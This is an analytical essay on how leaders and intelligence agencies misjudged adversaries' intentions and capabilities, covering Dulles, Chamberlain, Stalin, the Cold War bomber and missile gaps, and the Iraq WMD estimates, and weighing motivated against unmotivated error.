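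Motivated and unmotivated errors remain hard to tell apart. Acheson may have thought America's peaceful aims were obvious because he knew them so well, or he may have needed to think so to avoid admitting that the advance he supported risked a war with China. Even if he would have resisted correction, that wouldn't show his error was motivated, since Jervis's own first hypothesis implies that unmotivated beliefs resist correction too. Jervis concluded that scholars struggle to know when to take leaders' stated beliefs at face value. Such beliefs are often rationalisations, but hindsight makes it too easy for scholars to claim to see through them.

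### Dulles and the Soviet arms cuts

John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, is the standard example of a leader whom a rival could not reassure. In the mid-1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev cut his country's armed forces. Jervis, citing a study of Dulles by the political scientist Ole Holsti, says that Dulles saw a threatening motive in the cuts, which a disinterested observer would have considered at least partly cooperative. According to Holsti, Dulles read Soviet conciliation as weakness.

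This reading can make an image of an adversary almost impossible to disprove. Suppose Dulles thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the Soviet Union was hostile. If he thought a peaceful Soviet Union had a 60 per cent chance of cutting its forces and a hostile one only a 20 per cent chance, the cuts should have lowered his estimate of hostility to about 57 per cent. But if he believed that a hostile but weak Soviet Union was just as likely to cut its forces as a peaceful one, the cuts were no evidence of its intentions, and his estimate should have stayed at 80 per cent.

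So his conclusion could be sound if he had separate evidence that the Soviet Union was weak, but it would be circular if he inferred that weakness from the cuts and then used it to explain them. One can test for this by checking whether a leader believed the rival was weak before it made the concession.

Dulles had some reason to want to believe in Soviet weakness. If pressure had forced the cuts, his policy was working and he should continue it. If Khrushchev wanted better relations, Dulles would have had to consider concessions of his own. But a strong prior belief in Soviet hostility would have led him to the same view, and Dulles's case alone can't show which mattered more. It is also unclear how much his beliefs affected what the United States did. Jervis notes that the political scientist Michael Sullivan questioned the link.

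### British judgements of Germany

British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite error. According to Yarhi-Milo, most of them at first thought that Germany's aims were limited, and accepted Hitler's assurance that he had no territorial ambitions in the West beyond the Rhineland. When he sent troops into the Rhineland in March 1936, Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, concluded that Germany could not be trusted to keep its treaties, but Neville Chamberlain, who became prime minister the following year, did not change his mind.

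He did not change it when Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, either. He told colleagues that seizing all of Czechoslovakia would not fit Hitler's policy, which was to bring Germans into the Reich but not other nationalities. Jervis points out that this reading was tenable, because as long as Hitler demanded only areas where Germans lived, his behaviour was consistent with both unlimited ambition and a wish to unite the Germans.

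Chamberlain met Hitler three times during the crisis of September 1938 over the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. He wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon". That winter, intelligence reports suggested that Hitler was thinking of attacking the West. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, found them impossible to ignore, but Chamberlain doubted them and preferred the reassurances of Nevile Henderson, his ambassador in Berlin.

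Germany invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. Within days, Chamberlain told the Cabinet that they could not rely on any assurance from the Nazi leaders. He gave up his earlier view of Hitler because it could not account for the invasion, whereas a leader who believed only what he wanted to believe would have found another excuse for Hitler.

Chamberlain strongly wanted peace, and after September 1938 his reputation depended on his judgement of Hitler. Jervis thought that Churchill fitted evidence to his own beliefs just as Chamberlain did, but that fear of war, to the extent that it affected the appeasers' view of Hitler, gave them a bias their opponents did not share. The best evidence for this bias comes from the winter of 1938–39, when Halifax and Chamberlain had the same reports and only Chamberlain dismissed them. But Chamberlain had also spent more time with Hitler, and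 may honestly have thought that he had learned more from this than from the reports.

One of Jervis's remedies is for leaders to decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. Henderson did this in July 1937, when he wrote that he would not believe Germany had aggressive intentions towards Britain unless it went back on the 1935 naval agreement, which limited the size of the German fleet. Hitler did not renounce the agreement until April 1939, a month after his troops had entered Prague, which was too late for Henderson's test to be useful.

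The British underestimated Hitler's ambitions but greatly overestimated the threat from his bombers. They expected each ton of bombs to do about 25 times as much damage as it later did. They also expected German bombers to make British cities their main target, but Germany had built its air force mostly to support its army. Jervis considers the overestimate mainly a motivated error. The appeasers could use the estimates to argue that war would be terrible, and their opponents could use them to argue that Germany was aggressive and that Britain should rearm. The Royal Air Force, which produced much of the intelligence, also had an interest in bombers being seen as important.

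Jervis's best evidence is how little work went into the estimates. Nearly all of them extrapolated from a few raids on London in the First World War, and nobody commissioned a competing study, although much of British policy depended on the answer. This suggests that people were content with the figure they had. But if both sides of a debate have a motive for the same belief, one could probably find a motive for almost any belief. The panic caused by the earlier raids might also explain the error, as Jervis accepts in part.

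### Stalin in 1941 and Israel in 1973

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, less than two years after the two countries had signed a non-aggression pact. Stalin had received many warnings, including some from Britain and his own spies, but did not put his forces on alert until the night of the attack. He had strong reason to hope that the warnings were false, because his army needed more time to prepare.

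Stalin also had reasons to expect the warnings of a German attack to be false. Britain, already at war with Germany, would gain if the Soviet Union joined in, so its warnings were suspect. An attack would also mean that Hitler was starting a second war before he had finished the first. Stalin worried, too, that preparing openly might provoke an attack. Jervis suggested that people are especially alert to signs of grave danger if they think they can protect themselves after detecting it. A leader who thinks precautions would make an attack more likely has less reason to look for such signs and more reason to take comfort in their absence.

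Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel on 6 October 1973. Jervis, citing Stein's study of the Israeli decisions, says Israel had believed, partly because of lessons Israelis had drawn from earlier wars, that Egypt feared an Israeli attack. If that was why Egypt was preparing, its troop movements were no cause for alarm, and an Israeli mobilisation might have frightened it further. Seeing the dispute from the rival's side, which might have helped Acheson, made the Israelis less prepared.

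The belief that Egypt was too weak and frightened to fight was also convenient. Israel depends on reservists, so mobilising takes people away from their jobs, and the belief made this seem unnecessary. Israel had also held the Sinai Peninsula since defeating Egypt in 1967, and if Egypt would not fight, Israel did not have to choose between returning the territory and risking a war.

But Israelis also had good reason to expect that Egypt would lose a war, so it was natural to infer that Egypt would not start one. The inference was wrong because Egypt found the existing situation intolerable. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis describes the same error in American judgements of Japan in 1941 and China in 1950. A state that is satisfied with the status quo often fails to see how much its rival expects to lose by doing nothing. People can misjudge a rival's situation in this way without any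 wish to be complacent.

Stalin and the Israelis both wanted to believe what their previous experience also supported, so their cases are consistent with wishful thinking but can't establish it. Cases in which hopes and expectations conflict, such as American judgements of North Vietnam, are more informative.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies looked at

Yarhi-Milo used archives to compare three explanations of how observers judge an adversary's intentions. The first is that they look at its military strength. The second is that they look at its other costly actions, such as invading a country, withdrawing from one or signing a binding treaty. The third is that they attend to evidence selectively, with leaders relying on their own theories and personal impressions and intelligence agencies relying on what they know best, usually the adversary's weapons. In three cases, she examined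 which evidence people cited and what had happened just before they changed their minds.

The table gives her verdict on how well each explanation fitted the leaders, and shows what the intelligence estimates mainly used.

| Case | Leaders: own theories and impressions | Leaders: costly actions | Leaders: military strength | Intelligence estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter administration on the Soviet Union, 1977–80 | strong | moderate | weak | military strength |
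| Reagan administration on the Soviet Union, 1985–88 | strong | moderate | weak | military strength |
| British Cabinet on Germany, 1934–39 | strong | partial | weak | military strength |

President Carter's advisers interpreted the same Soviet actions differently. In 1978, his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant, and did not mention Soviet weapons. Brzezinski soon saw Soviet interventions in Africa as part of a grand design, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were taking opportunities as they arose. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter adopted Brzezinski's view, but Vance still thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive.

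Carter changed his mind partly for personal reasons. He believed he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, at their summit that June, and was furious at Brezhnev's justification for the invasion. Yarhi-Milo cites Lebow and Stein, who thought Carter exaggerated how much the Soviet action was aimed at him.

President Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev because of their four summits and Soviet concessions such as the withdrawal from Afghanistan. His secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same concessions but never came to trust Gorbachev. Reagan judged Gorbachev much as Chamberlain had judged Hitler, by meeting him and deciding that he was sincere. Personal impressions can therefore lead someone to trust the wrong person, but they can also help a leader notice a real change in a rival.

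American intelligence agencies were slower than Reagan to change their view. Through 1988, they treated Gorbachev's concessions as tactics forced on him by economic trouble, much as Dulles had interpreted Khrushchev's cuts. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, they still warned in an estimate of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. George Tenet, a later director of central intelligence, said that intelligence is better at counting people than at working out what they are thinking.

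Counting weapons did not always make agencies alarmist. In April 1938, the British military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Yarhi-Milo also found some circular reasoning in the American estimates. Analysts projected Soviet forces from assumptions about Soviet intentions, then inferred intentions from those projections.

Her results suggest that leaders' beliefs did not simply follow from their jobs. Weinberger and Vance both defended their views of the Soviet Union long after leaving office, when they had no department to protect, though they may still have been protecting their reputations. The British Foreign Office was also more worried about Germany than the military chiefs were, although the military would have gained more from rearmament.

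The selective attention explanation had an advantage in this comparison because it is so broad that few of the leaders' reactions would contradict it. It covers responses to a prior belief, a theory about how states behave or a vivid meeting. Yarhi-Milo acknowledges that it can't predict when a leader will change his mind, only which leaders are likely to do so more readily. The evidence against the military strength explanation is more decisive, since German forces grew enormously in the 1930s and British leaders still did not judge Hitler's intentions mainly by them.

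### Should a prudent government assume the worst?

Rosato argues that states cannot learn enough about each other's intentions to relax, which suggests a different view of all these cases. John Mearsheimer, also a realist political scientist, holds that leaders must "assume the worst" about their adversaries because no authority stands above states to protect them. On this view, Dulles was prudent whatever Khrushchev intended, and Chamberlain was reckless to stake his country's safety on his impression of one man.

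Yarhi-Milo found that leaders do not always assume the worst and that they treat judging intentions as a central part of their work. This counts against realism as a description of how leaders behave, but it does not show that they are wise to behave this way.

A better answer weighs the harm that each mistake could do. Jervis reports that Richard Perle, an American defence official, once recommended building up arms whenever Soviet intentions were in doubt, since if the Soviets proved peaceful, only money would be lost. But the build-up may also frighten a peaceful rival into arming, which then seems to confirm the original suspicion. Jervis argues that leaders should weigh the expected harm of starting such a cycle needlessly against the expected harm of trusting an enemy. He accepts that they might reasonably judge the second to be greater. But they can't make the comparison without estimating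 the rival's intentions, which the realist argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

Assuming the worst can also lead to a softer policy. The British assumed the worst about German bombers, which made them more willing to conciliate Hitler. Jervis calls this "self-deterrence" and suspected that American fears of a Soviet first strike in the early 1980s might have a similar effect.

Few states are strong enough to treat every rival as an enemy, and deciding which rival is more dangerous requires some judgement of what each one wants. Between 1882 and 1898, France tried to strengthen its position against Germany while also contesting British control of Egypt. It could perhaps have fought one of them, but not both. French leaders avoided the choice until the Fashoda crisis of 1898, a colonial dispute over the upper Nile in which Britain showed that it was willing to go to war.

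The realists are right that judgements of a rival's intentions will often be wrong. That uncertainty justifies some preparation, but not unlimited preparation. Jervis recommended policies that would not fail disastrously if their assumptions about the rival were mistaken. They would combine a visible willingness to fight with credible reassurance, to avoid emboldening an aggressor or provoking a frightened state. He admitted that neither governments nor scholars had fully worked out how to do this.

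### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Anyone who knows that Germany invaded Czechoslovakia will find it hard to judge fairly what Chamberlain should have believed in 1938. Jervis imagined that Hitler had left Czechoslovakia alone for a while and instead made demands on Poland like those he made in the summer of 1939. In that case, the theory that Hitler only wanted to unite the Germans would have stayed plausible longer, and Chamberlain would have been wrong for longer without reasoning any worse.

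It can also be hard to establish what leaders believed. Holsti and two colleagues measured perceptions before the First World War by coding the documents that governments produced in the last six weeks of peace. Jervis objected that their method did not measure perceptions accurately. He later noted that their figures suggested pessimism about the war, whereas the participants seem to have been optimistic. Weinberger's private papers were still classified when Yarhi-Milo wrote, so she had to rely on his memoirs and interviews, in which he had an obvious interest in seeming consistent.

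Historians also study conflicts more than peaceful relations. Jervis pointed out that we therefore know little about whether states at peace see each other accurately. He suspected that they stay at peace more often out of routine and because they have little freedom to do otherwise than because they see each other accurately.

Studying only cases that ended badly makes leaders look more foolish than they are. Suppose a government receives 40 warnings of attack, and only 2 are true. A leader who dismisses them all is right 38 times. A historian of surprise attacks will study the other 2 and find that the leader ignored a warning both times. To know whether the leader was biased, the historian would also have to study the 38 false alarms and ask whether the true warnings looked any different from them at the time.

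Some serious misjudgements never become case studies because nothing goes wrong. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger feared a Soviet first strike, yet they agreed to ban effective missile defences without restricting the weapons that could carry out such a strike. Jervis argues that the agreement would have left the United States vulnerable if their view of the Soviet Union had been correct, but they had overestimated the threat.

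## Intelligence estimates, the later record and the interests behind them

A forecast that a rival will have 500 missiles in 1961 is easier to check than a leader's judgement of the rival's character, because the missiles can later be counted. American intelligence agencies made many such forecasts about the Soviet Union, which the government has since declassified. The agencies saw much of the same evidence but had different budgets to protect, and they put their disagreements in writing.

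Most of the forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, joint assessments in which agencies could record disagreement in footnotes. The forecasts were about capabilities, but making them required a view of intentions, because the number of missiles a state will have in five years depends on how many it wants.

### The bomber gap

At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 long-range Bison bombers flying past. Air Force Intelligence inferred that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many. Its analysts worked out the floor space of the Bison factory from captured German photographs, assumed that the factory ran two shifts and would grow more efficient, and added a second factory they expected the Soviets to build.

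Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints an account by the journalist Fred Kaplan, who thinks another assumption mattered more. The agencies believed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to attack a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers, so evidence that pointed to about that number looked sound to them.

Economists at the CIA doubted the Air Force's forecast of Soviet bomber numbers. The armed services were in charge of military intelligence at the time, but the economists had obtained the bomber data by offering to calculate Soviet military spending. In photographs of Bison bombers, they found tail numbers 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, for example, but none from 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory built bombers in batches of five. The Air Force had assumed batches of ten, so its forecast was about twice what it should have been.

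The table combines Kaplan's figures with those of Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Their totals for the joint forecasts differ somewhat.

| Forecast | Made by | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers by about 1960 (made in 1956) | agencies jointly, in Kaplan's account | 500 | never more than 150 |
| Heavy bombers (made in 1955–57) | agencies jointly, in Garthoff's account | 700–800 | never more than 150 |
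| Bisons (highest forecast) | Air Force | 600–800 | never more than 150 heavy bombers of all types |
| Bisons (by 1957) | CIA economists | about half the joint forecast | never more than 150 heavy bombers of all types |
| Refuelling tankers by 1959 (made in 1954) | agencies jointly | 850 | about 70 |

A large Soviet bomber force would have justified a large American one and a bigger share of the defence budget for the Air Force. Army Intelligence, whose service competed for that money, sided with the CIA's economists. According to Kaplan, the economists were also eager to work on strategic forces, and proving the Air Force wrong was the best way to get that work. Each side took the position that served its interests, although only the economists' side was right.

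The Air Force replied, reasonably, that the sample of tail numbers was too small to outweigh the other evidence. The argument was still going on in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and people began to worry about missiles.

### The missile gap

Between 1954 and early 1957, the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) ready for use in 1960 or 1961. These first forecasts were nearly right. In December 1957, after Sputnik and a successful Soviet ICBM test, the agencies instead forecast 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, when the Soviet Union had four.

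The Air Force and the CIA agreed on that forecast, so their rivalry can't explain it. Kaplan argues that analysts took the figure of 500 from the failing bomber forecast and applied it to missiles, which let them go on believing that the Soviet Union was preparing to attack. They also had very little information, and some of it was false. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. When his son asked him at the time why he exaggerated, Khrushchev said that what counted was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

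By 1960 the agencies disagreed. The table, based on the estimates that Bird and Bird collected, shows how many ICBM launchers each expected.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Air Force | CIA or majority | Army and Navy | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 185 | 140–200 | low end of majority range | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 640 | 350–450 | low end of majority range | 91 |
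| August 1960 | mid-1961 | about 200 | between the others | about 50 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 700 | 400 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | at least 120 | 50–100 | "a few" | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 550 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 91 |

The Air Force had the most to gain from a large Soviet missile force, and it gave the highest forecast in every row but the first. The Army and Navy gave the lowest forecasts throughout and came closest to the truth. They also had an interest in the outcome, since they would not get the money that went to Air Force missiles. The Navy's interest was mixed, because Soviet missiles that could destroy American airfields would also have strengthened the case for its own missile submarines.

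The State Department fits the pattern badly. It had no missile budget, yet in August 1960 its intelligence office chose a level between the CIA's forecast and the Air Force's. Some of the Air Force's alarm may therefore have come from a view of Soviet aims that State Department officials also held.

When Soviet ICBM tests stopped for a long time in 1958 and 1959, the CIA, Army and Navy concluded that the missile had problems, while the Air Force concluded that it worked and was already entering service. The Air Force also briefed the other agencies on a long list of suspected launch sites without giving them the data behind it. Colonel Earl McFarland, the Air Force officer who chaired the agencies' joint missile committee, had to demand the data from his own service. A working group then examined about 95 places and could confirm only the known test range.

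The lack of launch sites was hard to interpret because American spy planes had not photographed much of the Soviet Union. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would have required up to 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to hide.

Satellite photographs and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, settled the matter in 1961. That September, the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, predicting a faster and larger build-up than the other agencies did. Its dissent is better evidence of bias than its earlier forecasts, because a lack of information could no longer explain it. But its intelligence chief had argued since at least early 1960 that Moscow wanted enough superiority to dictate to the United States or destroy it, and anyone who sincerely believed that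 would have expected the missiles to come soon.

The CIA published Bird and Bird's collection and Garthoff's history, and both works are favorable to it. Garthoff judges the CIA's record probably the best of any agency's and the least affected by institutional interest. It is plausible that institutional interest affected the CIA least, but its August 1960 forecast for mid-1963 was still more than four times the actual number.

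### When the forecasts were too low

By the early 1970s, many critics of the arms race believed that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested this belief in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) by collecting 51 predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from annual statements by secretaries of defense between 1962 and 1972. He left out short-term predictions, which mostly counted launchers already under construction. He found that the United States had systematically underestimated Soviet deployments, and for far longer than the roughly three years of the missile gap.

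In February 1962, for example, the secretary predicted between 350 and 650 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1967. According to Garthoff, there were nearly 700.

Wohlstetter used public statements partly because the secretary of defense had said that the top of his range was higher than the highest figure in the secret estimates. The secret estimates, which Garthoff went through year by year, were also too low. Any reasons the secretary may have had for choosing a low number, such as wanting to hold down spending on missiles, would therefore not fully explain the underestimates.

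| Date of estimate | Forecast for | ICBM launchers expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | mid-1969 | 400–700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | mid-1970 | 500–800 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | 1,601 |

In 1964, the Air Force dissented with a forecast of 600 to 900 missiles, which was higher than the other agencies' forecasts but still far too low. It therefore gave the highest forecast both in 1960, when all the agencies expected too many missiles, and in 1964, when they all expected too few. Its interest may explain why it forecast more than the others, but not why they all erred in the same direction each time. Garthoff attributes those errors to assumptions the agencies shared. In the late 1950s they assumed the worst about Soviet aims, and in the mid-1960s they assumed that the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles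 to deter an attack.

An article in The New York Review of Books claimed that predictions of the Soviet threat had been consistently exaggerated for twenty years, but that is wrong, at least for ICBM numbers.

The agencies also underestimated weapons that could reach Europe but not America, even during the missile gap. In February 1960, they expected the Soviet Union to deploy 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles and then stop, but it deployed 709. Wohlstetter estimated that this error was about as large by 1963 as the overestimate of ICBMs. He blamed American ethnocentrism, and Garthoff similarly blamed analysts for assuming that Soviet planners cared most about the same weapons as Americans did. Self-interest could produce the same error, because Soviet missiles that could not reach America gave the American air force a weaker case for funding the intercontinental missiles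 it wanted.

American estimates of Soviet military manpower were first much too low and later too high. The real figure rose from under 4 million in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, then fell to about 4 million, while the American estimate stayed between 4 and 4.5 million for most of the 1950s. These errors look like inertia. In 1960, however, Khrushchev gave the figure as 3.6 million, and the CIA asked each American service to justify its estimate of its Soviet counterpart. The services gave a higher total than before. When pressed for details, they often had none, and the agencies eventually accepted Khrushchev's number as substantially correct.

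### Forecasts scored in bulk

Famous errors are a poor guide to how often intelligence agencies are wrong. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them well calibrated, meaning events they called 80 per cent likely happened about 80 per cent of the time. But the national security officials in Jeffrey Friedman's study were badly overconfident.

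*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that forecasts in MIT's *Technology Review* were much less accurate than recently scored strategic intelligence forecasts. Of 40 technologies the magazine had named as coming breakthroughs, only four reached $10 billion in sales. One explanation the paper offers is that intelligence analysts have to account for their forecasts, which fits Tetlock's experiments on accountability.

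*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes forecasting competitions that the American intelligence agencies ran between 2011 and 2015. Five university groups forecast hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. The organisers used the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If a clash doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a probability of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.81, while one who gave it 0.6 receives 0.36. Forecasters who exaggerate a threat to win attention therefore score worse in such a competition, but they may face no penalty for doing so in a budget hearing.

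Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the rules intelligence analysts learn as good practice come from respected insiders and have had little scientific testing. They suspect that some of these rules make analysis worse.

The Canadian result shows that professional analysts can forecast well, but it is a weak guide to cases like the missile gap. An agency could be well calibrated over hundreds of routine questions and still be badly wrong about the few that determine its budget. Also, a forecast can be scored only if we can observe whether it came true. A forecast of what a rival would do if we disarmed can't be scored unless we disarm.

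### How an interest gets into an estimate

An agency can make a threat look large without inventing anything, by choosing which question to answer. Until January 1960, American officials told Congress how many missiles the Soviet Union could build. That month the secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, switched to how many it probably would build, and much of the missile gap disappeared. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, by the former intelligence official Greg Thielmann, finds the earlier practice again in the 1999 estimate of foreign missile threats, which included both kinds of forecast but opened with what Iran "could" do.

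Analysts may lean towards the worst case even when they aren't thinking about budgets. Garthoff explains that they saw an underestimate as a possible disaster and an overestimate as a little too much insurance. They hardly considered that Soviet plans might depend on American ones, so the extra insurance could increase the threat.

Governments also hire assessors who could profit from their own findings. Thielmann notes that the firms best able to judge a foreign missile defence are often those that could win contracts to defeat it or to build an American version. Thomas Lanphier was an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM. In 1958 he told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was missing Soviet missile tests. Symington, who hoped to run for president, took him to confront the head of the CIA.

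Industry experts do not always push threat estimates up, even though forensic experts in the experiment described earlier leaned towards whichever side had hired them. In August 1959, the CIA consulted a panel under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft that included people from other weapons firms and the services' missile programmes. The panel decided that the Soviet ICBM programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace, contradicting the agencies' belief in a crash programme. Two years later, with different members, it put the number of working launch pads at no more than 25. The panel brought the estimates down both times, although its 1959 forecast of up to 400 or 500 missiles by late 1962 was still far too high.

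One agency's exaggeration matters more when others have little reason to challenge it. Jack Snyder explained in *Myths of Empire* (1991) that this can happen when groups with narrow interests trade support, each going along with the others' alarms in return for help with its own. In Germany before the First World War, industrialists and the navy wanted a battle fleet, which antagonised Britain, and landowners wanted grain tariffs, which antagonised Russia. Germany made enemies of both, and neither group had much reason to point out that the other was exaggerating. Thielmann observes that during the missile gap, the Air Force gained from high estimates and Democratic politicians gained from quoting them against a Republican president.

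A president can ignore an estimate he dislikes, and trying to change it risks a scandal. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, suggests that leaders try anyway when they have committed themselves to a controversial policy and need public support. Intelligence agencies' endorsement is unusually persuasive because people assume they know secrets. Rovner distinguishes direct politicisation, in which leaders reward or threaten analysts to change a conclusion, from indirect politicisation, in which leaders let analysts know which conclusion they would like. He compared six cases in pairs and found that domestic politics explained politicisation better than the habits of organisations or the personalities involved.

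In the Cato Institute chapter on threat inflation, Benjamin Friedman argues that the United States can pursue ambitious policies abroad because it is powerful and safe, and because the cost is spread thinly over all taxpayers. Its leaders pursue many of these policies for reasons other than safety, but they need threats to justify them because danger is the most persuasive argument. The agencies and firms that carry out the policies then have a reason to keep promoting the threat after the danger has passed. On this account, the policy produces the threat estimate, so better intelligence would change little.

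Friedman believes that leaders mostly mislead the public on purpose, and that scholars prefer to talk about misperception because it makes their expertise look useful. He is probably right that scholars neglect dishonesty. But the missile gap is a poor example of dishonesty, because the agencies' secret estimates were as wrong as the public ones.

Public debate ought to expose exaggeration, and sometimes rivalry between interests does expose it. Friedman gives the example of an air force that corrects an army's inflated threat because it fears losing money to the army, much as the Army corrected the Air Force's claims in the 1950s. Kaufmann explained why debate failed before the Iraq War. The White House controlled the secret intelligence and could choose what to release. People trusted its claims more than a critic's, especially after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the press and the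 opposition party did little to test them.

### Iraq

In October 2002, the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, although Saddam Hussein hoped to resume work once sanctions ended.

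Analysts could have made much of this mistake without any pressure. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been closer to a nuclear weapon than they had thought, and they did not want to be fooled again. Saddam had also obstructed inspectors for years, which suggested that he had something to hide. For biological weapons, the agencies relied heavily on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. French and German intelligence services also suspected that Iraq had forbidden weapons, even though their governments opposed the war. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the services shared information and Curveball was a German source. Still, it shows that people could make the central error without wanting an invasion.

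The disagreements among American agencies had more to do with expertise than with budgets. The CIA thought that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were for something else. The Air Force, which had been so alarmed in 1960, doubted that Iraq had designed its small drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents. The State Department's intelligence office found the evidence for a revived nuclear programme inadequate.

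Several official inquiries looked for political pressure. The Senate intelligence committee reported in July 2004 that the evidence did not support most of the main judgements in the October estimate, but it found no sign that officials had pressed analysts to change them. President Bush's commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reached the same conclusion about pressure in 2005, but added that analysts had worked in a climate that discouraged doubt. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found no deliberate distortion, but it found that the government's published dossier of September 2002 had made the intelligence seem firmer than it was.

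Critics thought these inquiries had defined pressure too narrowly. Three Democrats on the Senate committee disputed its finding. Paul Pillar, the senior American analyst for the Middle East at the time, wrote in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. He described unspoken pressure, in which analysts knew which reports would be welcome and the administration kept asking about some subjects and not others. Rovner calls this indirect politicisation, and asking analysts whether anyone had ordered them to change a conclusion is a poor way to detect it. The Silberman–Robb commission also had no authority to study how policymakers had used the intelligence.

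The order of events supports Pillar. Vice President Cheney declared in August 2002 that there was no doubt Iraq had such weapons. The agencies wrote their joint estimate in a few weeks that autumn because senators, not the White House, had asked for one. The estimate therefore wasn't what persuaded the administration to confront Iraq.

Politics had a clearer effect on what the public heard. The agencies' published version of their October estimate left out many of the doubts in the secret one. In 2008, the Senate committee found that officials' statements about weapons mostly had some basis in the intelligence but hid serious disagreements. It found no basis in the intelligence for their suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda had a partnership. Most of the committee's Republicans rejected that report as partisan. Sir John Chilcot's British inquiry concluded in 2016 that ministers had presented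 the threat with unjustified certainty.

The belief that Iraq had some forbidden weapons was probably an honest error, and analysts had held a weaker form of it before anyone planned a war. The wish to win consent for war had much more influence on how certain leaders sounded and how prominent the nuclear threat became. Pressure may also have kept analysts from reconsidering. Rovner argues that politicised agencies become tied to their conclusions and learn less from new evidence. The agencies in this case did not seriously revise their conclusions when UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles.

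### Interests that favour reassurance

In 1967, American commanders in Vietnam put the enemy's strength at under 300,000. Some CIA analysts thought it was closer to 500,000, mainly because they included part-time village militia. The commanders had been telling the public that they were wearing the enemy down, and a sudden increase in the total would have embarrassed them. They also had an honest argument for excluding the militia, many of whom were barely armed. The CIA gave way, and the joint estimate left the militia out. In Rovner's case study of Vietnam, the Johnson administration first ignored intelligence and later politicised it.

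A wish to save money can also bias estimates. When Gates switched to probable Soviet missile numbers in January 1960, Senator Lyndon Johnson called a hearing to find out why the government had changed the basis of its estimates. President Eisenhower wanted to limit defence spending, so his critics had reason to be suspicious of the change. The new forecast was more accurate than the old one, though still much too high.

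Friedman expects exporters to play down a threat when the response would close a market to them. More generally, he argues that a government's reaction depends on who gains and who loses. The government will probably do too much when a few people benefit and everyone shares the cost, as with a new missile. It may do almost nothing when everyone benefits but the losses fall on a few. A ban on selling machine tools to a rival, for instance, would hurt a handful of manufacturers badly and make everyone else slightly safer. Only the manufacturers would bother to hire experts, who would testify that the rival uses the tools to make civilian goods such as tractors. Debate should be most balanced when both the winners and the losers have a lot at stake.

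Exaggerating the threat doesn't always help those who want to spend, either. Wohlstetter pointed out that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, argued against a large missile defence on the grounds that the Soviet Union could overwhelm it. A bigger threat made the defence look more futile, so an official who wanted it would have preferred a threat small enough for it to stop.

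### Did the interest cause the estimate?

The Air Force forecast the most Soviet missiles and had the most to gain from a high forecast. We would expect this if its interest shaped the forecast, but people who thought the Soviet Union was dangerous may also have been more likely to join the Air Force. Ranking the agencies by their forecasts can't distinguish between these explanations.

A better test is whether the direction of the error changes with the interest. The American military overestimated Soviet missile strength when it wanted money to deter the Soviet Union, and gave the lowest count of enemy forces in Vietnam when it claimed to be winning there. A general tendency to fear the worst can't explain both. But the two cases involved different services and different kinds of evidence, so they prove little. A stronger test would use many estimates by the same agency, sorted by which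 answer would have suited the agency before checking their accuracy.

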